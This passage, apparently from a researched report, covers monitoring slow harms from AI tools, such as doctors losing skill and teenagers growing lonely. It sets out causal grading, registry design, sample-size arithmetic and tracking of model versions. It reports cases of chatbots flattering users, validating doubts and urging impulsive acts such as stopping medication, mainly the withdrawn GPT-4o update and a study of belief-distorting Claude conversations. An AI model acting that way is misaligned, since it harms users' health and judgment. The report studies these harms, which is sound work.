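| Named outcome | Finding fewer adenomas in examinations without AI | Severe loneliness |
| Threshold | Detection rate at least 5 percentage points below the doctor's own rate before AI | A score above a fixed cut-off on an established questionnaire |
| Minimum duration | Two consecutive samples of 200 examinations | Six months, confirmed by a second interview |
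| Comparison for the background rate | Similar doctors at hospitals without the tool | Teenagers of the same age, equally lonely at the start, who do not use companions |

The threshold for doctors shows why the background rate matters. Suppose a doctor's true detection rate stays at 28 percent. The rate observed in a sample of n examinations will still vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.28 × 0.72/200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

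The difference between two such samples, one from before AI and one from after, has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4.5 points. A drop of 5 points or more will therefore appear by chance in about 13 percent of doctors whose skill has not changed. If investigators require the drop in two consecutive later samples, this false alarm rate falls to about 5 percent. A stricter threshold would lower the rate further but miss more of the doctors whose skill had declined.

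So among 100 doctors who never used AI, about five would meet the definition by luck. If 15 of 100 doctors with AI met it, ten of those cases would be more than expected. Investigators could not say which ten, but if the groups were otherwise alike, they could say that AI probably contributed to about two-thirds of the cases:

(15 − 5)/15 ≈ 0.67

By the same formula, AI is more likely than not to have contributed to a typical case only if the rate among users is more than twice the background rate. Under the European Commission's draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A slow harm that raised the rate from 5 to 8 percent would fail that test in every individual case, even though it had affected three people in every hundred.

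### Grading confidence in the cause

Drug safety experts often have to judge whether a drug caused one patient's adverse event without a comparison group. A widely used scale for this comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the WHO's international database of suspected drug reactions. The WHO-UMC scale sorts cases into six categories, based mainly on whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the event, and what happens when the patient stops taking the drug.

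| Category | Main criteria for a drug | How it might apply to a doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it responds plausibly when the drug is withdrawn. The event is a specific, recognised effect. If necessary, giving the drug again confirms the link. | The rate recovers without AI and falls again when AI returns, with no other changes. Researchers would first have to establish loss of skill as a recognised effect of the tool. |
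| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to withdrawal is reasonable. | The rate recovers after several months without AI, while workload and patients stay the same. |
| Possible | The timing fits, but another cause could explain the event. | The rate fell after AI arrived, but the doctor's workload doubled in the same months. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible. | The rate began falling a year before AI arrived, when the doctor's eyesight worsened. |
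| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them. | The next set of examinations is due in a month. |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it. | Nobody measured the doctor's rate before AI arrived. |

On this scale, the Polish colonoscopy result would be no better than "possible", because the number of examinations nearly doubled after the tool arrived.

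Investigators can withdraw an AI tool for a few months and then restore it, which they could never do with an integrated gene. But this test works best for harms that go away when use stops. If a doctor's skill or a teenager's friendships do not recover, the AI may have done lasting damage, or it may never have been the cause. A strict reading of the scale would give low grades to some of the most persistent harms. In gene therapy, tissue tests can avoid this problem. AI harm leaves no such marker, so investigators should report the individual grade beside the group comparison, because either can mislead on its own.

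### Deciding whom to follow

The FDA's five screening questions concern what a gene therapy does to the body. An adapted set, also constructed here, concerns what an AI product does to a person's abilities and relationships:

1. Will people use the system, or be subject to it, regularly for a year or more? If no, passive reporting is probably enough. If yes, go to question 2.
2. Does it replace practice of a skill, or time with other people, in a way that could lead to serious harm? If yes, go to question 4. If no, go to question 3.
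3. Does the system remember its users and advise them on personal matters? If yes, go to question 4. If no, the delayed risk is low and follow-up may be unnecessary.
4. Could the effect outlast use? If studies show that it soon fades, occasional checks during use may be enough. If the answer is yes or unknown, plan follow-up and go to question 5.
5. Are the users still developing? If yes, follow them into adulthood. If no, base the period on how long the harm would take to appear.

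Question 4 corresponds to the FDA's question about persistence and borrows the rule that a sponsor must either test for persistence or assume it. Question 3 is there because an assistant with memory can carry a mistaken assumption about a user from one session to the next, as Li and colleagues point out.

**A spell checker** passes question 1 because people use it for decades. It replaces some spelling practice, but an adult who spells worse without it is rarely seriously harmed. It does not give personal advice, so the screen ends at question 3 with a low risk. The answer is less obvious for a child who is learning to write, although schools already test spelling and would probably notice a decline. A provider that expanded the spell checker to compose whole essays would have to repeat the screen, because composing an essay also involves working out an argument.

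**A diagnostic aid**, such as the polyp detector, goes from question 2 to question 4, because doctors still need to find polyps when the tool is unavailable or wrong. The Norwegian trial was too small to settle whether a loss of skill persists after doctors stop using the tool, so the provider should assume that it could. Investigators would follow the doctors and regularly test their unaided work. They could also check for harm to patients by looking for later bowel cancers in cancer registers. Trainees are adults, but their professional skills are still developing, so their tests should begin early.

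**A companion chatbot for teenagers** also reaches question 4, because it may replace friendships. Nobody knows whether any effect would last, and the users are still developing, so the screen calls for follow-up into adulthood, perhaps to age 25. As with an integrating vector, the call for follow-up means only that delayed harm is plausible. Investigators should also record improvements.

Li and colleagues would require less evidence for a bounded tool that performs an isolated task than for a persistent personal adviser. That is sensible for a spell checker, but the polyp detector is also a bounded tool, and a tool can erode a user's skill without storing any information about the user. The amount of information a system has about its user is therefore an incomplete guide to risk.

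### Are changed habits injuries?

New tools have long changed what people bother to learn. Most people no longer memorise telephone numbers, and few consider this an injury. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice before asking a friend may just prefer the chatbot. Critics could argue that calling such changes adverse events would present researchers' preferences as medical findings, and that a large enough study of any popular product would inevitably find "harm".

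Li and colleagues say that researchers must name a specific adverse outcome, and that both this standard and the evidence should be open to challenge. They also separate three things that are easily confused: how the system behaves, how people's use changes, and what happens to the people. For example, they cite a three-week study in which a chatbot that flattered its users affected both how they sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. Seeking more advice is a change in use, while being less satisfied with other people is an outcome that a researcher could reasonably name as adverse before the study began.

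Naming it beforehand matters for statistical reasons too. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, and a product affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A critic could publish that one result as proof of harm, and a provider could publish only the outcomes that improved. Publishing a fixed list of outcomes before anyone sees the data makes both harder.

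A fixed list of outcomes can miss a harm that nobody predicted, so investigators could also ask an open question at every interview and treat a repeated answer as a signal of possible harm. They would then add that outcome to the list and test for it in people whose answers had not suggested it.

Specifying an outcome in advance doesn't settle whether it is bad. A hospital might argue that a doctor who cannot find polyps without AI has lost nothing, because the AI is always there. Whether the hospital is right depends on facts it can check, such as how often the tool is unavailable and how often a skilled doctor catches its mistakes. Harm to friendship is harder to judge. A 25-year-old who has few friends, prefers a chatbot and is content would count as harmed under a definition based on the number of friends, but not under one based on severe loneliness. The people being followed should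 have a say in which definition investigators use.

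## How could a registry detect a slow AI harm and trace its cause?

A registry could detect a slow AI harm by enrolling tens of thousands of people before they become heavy users, recording how they use AI, and measuring the same outcomes in all of them every year. Tracing the cause would be harder, because heavy users may have differed from other people from the start, and few people now avoid AI altogether. The main published designs for recording AI harms are cheaper and rely on passive reporting.

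### How reports become a signal

Gailmard and colleagues presented one such design at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2025. It would make reporting mandatory only for severe events, and would protect companies that report promptly and openly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Without this protection, a company may keep quiet about a failure if a report could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. The design follows American aviation, where pilots can report near misses to a system run by NASA and receive immunity from some penalties.

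Companies and users would report problems through existing channels where possible. For example, a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the FDA as usual. Agencies would share the reports they received, and outside researchers could search anonymised versions for patterns. If ten hospitals reported the same wrong dose suggestion, that would point to a wider problem, even though each report alone would look like an isolated mistake.

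*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports as they arrived, and certain patterns would trigger action. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one of them behaves. The administrator could be the provider, a deployer or an outside body. A provider can fix its system at once but may ignore the findings, while an outside body has to rely on publicity or legal pressure for changes.

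Their main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the chatbot had begun to flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. People noticed the problem without a dedicated reporting system because the change was sudden, affected almost everyone and was easy to show in a screenshot.

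When the pattern is less obvious, an administrator needs a rule for deciding whether it could be due to chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) provides one for finding groups that suffer more harm than others. The administrator compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed, and updates the comparison with each new report.

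One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose young men make up 10 percent of the people who receive a vaccine, and an analyst wants to know whether they file more than twice their share of the reports, meaning more than 20 percent. The analyst starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.4 for every report from a young man and by 0.9 for every other report. If young men file exactly 20 percent of the reports, the score stays level on average:

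0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

If they file half of the reports, the score grows by a factor of 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 with every two reports. The score that triggers an alarm is the number of groups the analyst is watching divided by the highest acceptable chance of any false alarm. For 29 groups and a 10 percent chance, it is 29/0.1 = 290, which the score would reach after about 50 reports. Dai and colleagues use a more elaborate version that adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

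The researchers tried the betting test on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects them from American patients, doctors and manufacturers. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. A faster version, with a less exact guarantee against false alarms, would have flagged them a month earlier, after only 34 reports. The researchers had the advantage of already knowing which illness to look for.

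A group may also file many reports because its members are quicker to complain. The method allows for this if the analyst can put a limit on how much more readily any group reports harm than the average. For example, if that limit is 1.25 times the average, a group that files 1.75 times as many reports as expected for its size must have at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

This test has two weaknesses for slow AI harms. The analyst must know who uses the system, and usually only the provider has that information. The test also compares groups with one another, so it would find nothing if a chatbot made users of every age and sex equally lonely.

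### Harms that users do not recognise

Both reporting designs depend on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it to AI, a limit that Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. People can be badly wrong about how a tool affects them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI but believed it made them 20 to 24 percent faster. Those developers had no reason to file a report. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then.

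*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), the year-long study of cancer specialists that Denton and colleagues cite, calls such harms "asymptomatic". In workshops, the specialists described becoming slightly less vigilant at first, while their measured performance improved. The loss of skill and professional autonomy came later. Anyone who checked only the specialists' results early on would have concluded that the tool was a success.

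Users may even like the conversations that put them at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But among the conversations that users chose to rate, the riskier ones received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

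In roughly 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Most said they still held the belief and expressed no regret. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them were quicker to see a problem, and many said they regretted it at once. A reporting system would probably get reports from the second group and miss most of the first.

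Friends and relatives can fill part of this gap, and a system for aggregated individual reporting could accept their reports. In spring 2025, Reddit users described mental health crises, including spiritual delusions, that had developed over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues note that ChatGPT's April update could not fully explain these cases, so withdrawing it could not fully solve the problem. But a relative is more likely to notice a delusion than a gradual loss of interest in friends, which can look like an ordinary part of growing up.

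### What an active registry would record

In an active registry, investigators contact everyone on a schedule, so nobody has to notice a harm first. The United States uses both kinds of system to monitor vaccine safety. VAERS relies on reports, while the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records from large medical organisations to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Gailmard and colleagues note that analysts find problems faster when they test the Datalink's records repeatedly as new data come in.

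Investigators building a similar registry for teenagers and companion chatbots could invite every eleven-year-old in a broad sample of schools, whether or not the child used a chatbot. Recruiting through a companion app would be easier, but it would leave out non-users and anyone who had already quit because the app made them unhappy. Investigators would also need several ways to contact each family, to avoid losing most of their participants as the Character.AI survey did.

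At enrolment, investigators would take baseline measurements of each child's loneliness, friendships, mood, concentration and school performance. They would need to do this before heavy use begins. Otherwise, they could not tell from the measurements whether a lonely child became lonely before or after starting to use the chatbot. Many children will already have started. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. Investigators could still enrol existing users but should analyse them separately, because children who kept using a companion may have had better experiences than those who tried one and stopped.

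**Exposure.** People estimate their screen time poorly, so the registry should take exposure from usage logs. With the family's permission, the provider could send a monthly summary of minutes of use, late-night sessions, the share of conversations about personal matters, and the model versions involved. The Claude study shows that software can sort conversations by type without researchers reading each one. But privacy restrictions limited the study to one conversation at a time, so Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the same person became more dependent from month to month. A registry could link a person's conversations if that person agreed.

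Logs can also be incomplete, because a teenager may use three chatbots or borrow a friend's account. Logs do not record why someone uses a chatbot, which may matter more than how often. Investigators should therefore ask participants what other products they use and what they use them all for.

**Outcomes.** Every year, all participants would answer the same questions and do some schoolwork without AI. Investigators could add diagnoses from health records and results from supervised exams. These records would also show some outcomes for people who had stopped answering questionnaires, reducing the bias from loss to follow-up. Linking records is easiest in countries such as Denmark, where public registers identify each person by the same number. But health records miss teenagers who never see a doctor, and a change in how doctors diagnose patients can be mistaken for a new illness.

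Conversations with an AI companion can contain sexual, medical and family secrets, some of them about people who never agreed to take part. Investigators should ask separately for permission to send questionnaires, receive usage totals and link records, so that a family can accept one and refuse another. They do not need to read the conversations or share questionnaire answers with the provider. An independent body could keep the list that connects names to study numbers. A child who reaches adulthood would decide whether to continue, as in gene therapy follow-up.

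People who refuse to share their chat logs may be the ones investigators most need to observe. A teenager who is hiding an intense relationship with a chatbot, for example, is unlikely to share the logs. Investigators can compare the questionnaire answers of people who share logs with those of people who don't, which would at least show how much the two groups differ. Investigators also need a plan for participants who report suicidal thoughts. They must help these participants, even though doing so may change the outcome the registry is trying to measure.

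### Getting data from companies

A provider can refuse to hand over its logs unless a law or contract requires it to. In the EU, for example, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the bloc's main law on online platforms, lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, through a national regulator, to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of dependence could qualify.

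The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. It is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The tier's duties may be too narrow for a registry. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users. A teenager's conversation about loneliness may involve no web search, and it is unclear whether researchers could obtain data about it. A companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU would fall outside this tier.

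Article 40 also covers only data that a company holds, so it would not provide exam results or questionnaire answers. Nor does it replace a family's consent to a study that follows a named child. It might be more useful for finding out how many people use a product, their ages and how long they use it. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures as an unsolved problem for passive reporting.

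### Separate baselines for each age group

An average over all users can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose 95 percent of a chatbot's users are adults whose sessions stay at 20 minutes, and 5 percent are teenagers whose sessions double from 20 minutes to 40. The overall average rises by only one minute:

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 21

Longer sessions with an AI might be a sign of healthy interest in an adult but of growing dependence in a teenager. "Watchtower", an October 2026 proposal by Williams and Scurrell, would therefore compare each age group with its own baseline. It divides life into six stages, from early childhood to 65 and over, and lists what monitors should measure at each. For teenagers, this includes how long they take to stop using a chatbot and how much time they spend with AI compared with people. For those aged 18 to 25, it includes how their unaided work changes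 over time.

Outside evaluators would do the monitoring. They would weigh how vulnerable the affected people are in deciding when to raise an alarm, so one grave case could count for more than many mild ones. Williams and Scurrell describe their age stages and the traits behind them as hypotheses that still need testing. They also do not specify how evaluators would track the same person from one stage to the next, which a registry would have to do.

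If a registry shows that 15-year-olds are more dependent on chatbots than 40-year-olds, the reason could be their age, or it could be that their generation grew up with chatbots. Enrolling a new group of eleven-year-olds every few years would help, because investigators could then compare people who were 15 in 2030 with people who were 15 in 2036. However, anything else that changed in those six years could also explain a difference.

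### How many people would a registry need?

The number depends on how common the outcome is without AI and how much AI might raise it. Suppose investigators compare equal numbers of users and non-users. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the yearly rate of the outcome among non-users and p₁ is the rate among users. The number 7.84 follows from the investigators' choice of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference when there is none.

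Suppose 1 percent of non-users develop severe depression each year, and chatbot use raises this to 1.2 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.011856) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600

If the harm takes ten years to appear, the registry needs 42,600 people in each group in the tenth year. If 5 percent of participants leave each year, about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) will remain after ten years, so about 71,000 people must enrol in each group, or 142,000 in total.

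Larger effects need far fewer people, because the difference between the rates is squared.

| Yearly rate without AI | Yearly rate with AI | Needed in each group in year ten | Must enrol in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,600 | 71,000 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 12,900 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,100 | 13,600 |

These figures assume that the investigators compare the groups in a single year. If chatbot use raised the annual rate from 1 to 1.2 percent in all ten years, they could combine the cases from every year. About 9.6 percent of non-users and 11.4 percent of users would have had the illness by the end, and about 4,500 people in each group would be enough if nobody left. If the harm appeared only in the last years, including the earlier years would not help in this way, so a registry for slow harms needs more people as well as more time.

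A registry would have to enrol even more people, about 850,000, to detect the smallest effect in the table separately at each of the six life stages.

Such studies are hard to expand partly because repeated contact is expensive. In their November 2026 paper on "alignment myopia", Denton and colleagues note that panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, and diary studies are hard to scale. A registry that began with 142,000 people and lost 5 percent a year would need almost 1.1 million yearly contacts over ten years, which would cost about $54 million at an assumed $50 each. Finding recruits would be less of a problem, since half that starting number, 71,000 people, is fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's search users in the EU.

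Denton and colleagues also observe that the results usually arrive after developers have finished a model and rarely influence how they train the next one. Companies train models largely on people's immediate reactions to single answers, which they can collect by the million at low cost. The paper calls for new infrastructure to turn long-term findings into training goals. Until that infrastructure exists, even a well-run registry might not change the products it studies.

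### When lonely people seek out chatbots

A large registry can show convincingly that chatbot users are more often depressed than non-users, but its size does not help to explain why. Depression carries no marker of chatbot use comparable to the vector DNA that can be found in a tumour after gene therapy, so investigators have to infer the cause by comparing people.

The main obstacle is confounding, which occurs when something else influences both the exposure and the outcome. Lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out a chatbot and also more likely to become depressed. Suppose 10 percent of lonely teenagers and 2 percent of others become depressed each year, and chatbots have no effect at all. If 60 percent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 20 percent of non-users, the rates will be:

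Heavy users: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

Non-users: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Heavy users would have nearly twice the rate of depression even though the chatbot had harmed nobody. Enrolling a million teenagers would only make the misleading figures more precise. Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would remove the difference, which is another reason to measure loneliness at the start. But investigators can adjust only for what they have measured, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because of bullying that the investigators never asked about.

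The comparison group of non-users is also shrinking. Most American teenagers already use chatbots, and those who still avoid them in a few years may differ from users in other ways, such as having strict parents or no internet access. They would also be exposed indirectly if their friends confide in chatbots and their teachers plan lessons with them. To detect the smallest effect in the table, a registry would need at least 19,400 non-users in the final year, however many users it enrolled.

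Investigators could compare heavy users with light users, or today's teenagers with those of 2019. The first comparison can miss a harm that begins with light use, and the second doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes since 2019, such as the pandemic.

### Better comparisons

The most direct remedy is to assign AI use at random. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports field experiments at a large Chinese teaching hospital, where medical novices learned to diagnose cancer. In the first experiment, researchers gave some novices AI during training, some during the later diagnostic task, some during both and some not at all. Comparing those who had AI only in training with those who never had it could then show how training with AI affected their unaided skill. Researchers could not keep thousands of teenagers away from chatbots for ten years, so a registry would need less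 complete methods.

**Staggered rollouts** give researchers a comparison group until everyone has the product. Suppose a group of 40 hospitals introduces an AI polyp detector in ten hospitals every six months, in random order. Researchers could compare doctors' unaided detection rates in hospitals that have the tool with rates in hospitals that are still waiting. The last ten hospitals would get the tool only 18 months after the first ten, so a harm that takes five years to develop would appear when every hospital already had it. Researchers could still check whether the harm appeared earlier in the hospitals that started earlier.

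**Randomised encouragement** leaves people free to choose but nudges some of them. Investigators might offer a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers a small reward for avoiding companion apps on school nights. Suppose this cuts the share of heavy users from 50 percent to 30 percent, and severe loneliness ends up 0.4 percentage points less common in the group with the offer. If the offer works only by reducing use, the effect on those who changed their habits is:

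0.4 / 0.2 = 2 percentage points

The investigators must compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Because only a fifth of those offered change their behaviour, the difference between the two groups is a fifth of the real effect, and the study needs about 25 times as many people as an experiment in which everyone complied.

A **dose-response** check tests whether the harm rises with use. Williams and Scurrell cite research on social media in which each additional hour of daily use was associated with 13 percent higher odds of depression in adolescents. If the increase were the same for every hour, three additional hours would mean 44 percent higher odds (1.13³ ≈ 1.44). This pattern supports a causal explanation but does not prove one, because the loneliest teenagers may also spend the most time online.

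**Sibling comparisons** control for some differences between families. If a girl who talked to an AI companion every evening from the age of 13 became isolated, and her sister who never used one did not, their parents' income, divorce or strictness is less likely to explain the difference. But siblings differ in temperament, and the girl may have wanted a companion because she was already more withdrawn. Investigators would also need many families in which only one child is a heavy user.

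**Negative controls** test for a link that AI could not have caused. Investigators could look up school absences from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the teenagers who became heavy users in 2026 were already missing more school than their peers in 2021, chatbots cannot have caused those absences, and whatever troubles did may also explain part of any difference in depression. Finding no link would be reassuring, but only about troubles that would have led to absences.

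These methods fail for different reasons, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than a larger sample analysed in one way. But they treat a chatbot as a single exposure, and Denton and colleagues want to know which model behaviours cause harm. The long-term effects of any one behaviour are hard to isolate because people encounter it alongside many other influences.

Providers could help with this, because technology companies routinely test changes by giving different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots did something similar for a month. If a provider recorded who received each version, and those users agreed to join a registry, investigators could compare the groups years later. To reveal a harm that builds up slowly, the groups would have to keep receiving different versions for much of that time.

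## What happens to follow-up when the model keeps changing?

Unlike gene therapy patients, chatbot users have a product that keeps changing, and two people using ChatGPT on the same evening may be talking to different models. Researchers can still follow these users for years, but if they don't know which versions each person used, averaging the results across all users can hide the harm caused by one version.

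### How often the product changes

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with six numbered generations in between, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.1 soon followed, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November. That makes ten generations in 467 days, or a new one about every seven and a half weeks.

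Anthropic has released models at a similar pace. Its schedule for retiring old models, *Model deprecations*, implies that it released five versions of Claude Opus between 5 February and 22 September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. At that rate, a fifteen-year follow-up study would span about 95 versions of Opus. Anthropic also retires models quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months.

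Version numbers understate the number of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show what happened in less than eight weeks to people who used ChatGPT's "Instant" models:

| Date in 2026 | Kind of change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | New instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality |
| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone |
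| 3 March | New model, GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

The January change affected only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Yet a friendlier personality, or fewer teasers at the end of each answer, could plausibly affect how attached people become to the model.

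People using the same version can also have different experiences. ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, and its memory gives each of them a different starting point. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that some companies and universities can keep older models for a while after everyone else has switched to newer ones. Even professional reviewers can test the wrong version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered early criticism by suggesting that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

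Sometimes the model changes in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats automatically continued on a newer model. Someone who had confided in one chat for months would then have been talking to a different model.

### How a harmful version disappears into the average

Suppose 1 percent of non-users develop severe depression each year. One chatbot version doubles that risk while people use it, and the other versions have no effect. If the harmful version accounts for a tenth of everyone's use, the yearly risk among users is:

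0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%

The relative risk (the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users) is therefore only 1.1. Using the sample-size formula for registries, investigators would need about 163,000 people in each group to detect it, compared with about 2,300 if every user had used only the harmful version.

The general rule is:

pooled relative risk = 1 + f × (R − 1)

where f is the harmful version's share of use and R is its own relative risk. The required sample grows very quickly as f shrinks.

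| Harmful version's share of use | Pooled relative risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 2,300 |
| Half | 1.5 | 7,700 |
| A quarter | 1.25 | 27,900 |
| A tenth | 1.1 | 163,000 |
| Five days in a year | 1.014 | 8.3 million |

The last row roughly matches the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. No registry could detect a doubled risk from such a brief exposure by comparing all users with all non-users.

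The effects of two versions can also cancel out. If one version raises the yearly risk from 1 to 1.5 percent and its successor lowers it from 1 to 0.5 percent, people who spend equal time with both will have the same average risk as non-users. Comparing these users with non-users would not reveal either effect, even if the study enrolled more people.

These calculations assume that a version affects people only while they use it. If a harm develops slowly, though, depression diagnosed in 2031 might stem from a version the person last used in 2026. Investigators who blamed the version in service at diagnosis would then blame the wrong one, so they need each person's full history of which versions they used and when.

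### Recording which version each person used

The obvious remedy is to keep a dated record of every participant's sessions, listing the model version, the system prompt, the user's settings, whether memory was on, and how long each session lasted.

Software should write this record as the model answers, because a provider may not know at the time what it is serving. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings. By mistake, it also shortened the time at a third setting, "Extended", and didn't restore it until 4 February, so a record based on what OpenAI meant to do would have been wrong for 25 days.

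Partial records of model use already exist. Anthropic lets developers export their usage by model and by API key, the credential their software uses to reach the model. A company with a companion app built on Claude could see from this export which models the app ran on and how much it used each one. To find out which customers used each model, the company would usually have to check its own logs.

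A good record of who used which version can greatly reduce the number of users a study must enrol. Suppose ten versions are in service, each user has only ever had one, and one of the ten doubles the risk. With that record, investigators need about 2,300 users of the harmful version, so they must enrol about 23,000 users in all, compared with 163,000 without it. They don't know in advance which version is harmful, so they would have to test all ten and use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the total to about 39,000.

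This saving depends on users having different histories. If a provider moves everyone to a new version on the same day, all regular users will have used the same versions in the same order, and researchers cannot use the record to separate a version's effect from anything else that happened while that version was in use. Assigning versions to users at random would avoid this.

Comparing users of different versions can also mislead, because providers do not assign versions at random. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would route the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model that doesn't reason at length. A simple comparison might find more depression among people who had often been answered by GPT-5 Instant, even if the model did not cause it. In March 2026, OpenAI switched paying users who reached their limit on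 GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model, so the heaviest users would have had the most exposure to it. The record should therefore include the reason for each switch.

### Withdrawing a version

Software that can be changed is safer than gene therapy in one respect. Doctors cannot remove a vector once it has integrated into a patient's DNA, but OpenAI replaced a bad model for everyone in about a day.

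OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. It began releasing this one on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

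The checks before release had given little warning. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy.

Restoring the old model on Tuesday ended the exposure, but it could not undo what people had already done. Someone might have stopped taking medication or left a partner that Saturday because the chatbot encouraged it. In its account, OpenAI explains how it trained, tested and withdrew the update, but does not mention any attempt to find out what had happened to the people who used it.

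A quick rollback is also less useful against slow harm. If a version causes harm that takes five years to appear, the provider will probably have retired that version years before anyone finds out. The finding would still matter for later versions that behave the same way, if researchers can identify them.

GPT-4o's retirement shows a different problem. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to it. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026).

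A forced retirement gives researchers a rare chance to see what happens when use stops, because the company chose the date and the users did not. With measurements from before and after 13 February, they could have checked whether attached users spent more time with friends once the model had gone. But they would have had to interpret the results carefully:

- The people who still chose GPT-4o in its last weeks were probably those most attached to it. Comparing them with users of newer models would mix up the effect of GPT-4o with their reasons for staying.
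- Losing the model may itself have hurt some of them. A rise in distress after the retirement could be a sign of earlier dependence, a reaction to the loss, or both.
- The exposure may not have ended. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to developers, so a user could have moved to another company's app and carried on with the same model under a different name.

### Grouping versions by what they do

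Researchers do not have to treat every version as a separate product. Early studies of smoking and lung cancer classified people mainly by how much they smoked, more than by brand. If any companion chatbot that is always available tends to displace friends, all versions share that harm, and frequent updates will not reduce it. Researchers can then pool the users of all companion chatbots, whichever company made them.

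Pooling by class of product is a good start, but it will miss a harm that only some designs cause. Design mattered in both the British trial of warm and cold chatbots and the Turkish experiment with hints, so investigators could group versions by features such as warmth, memory, or the tendency to give complete answers.

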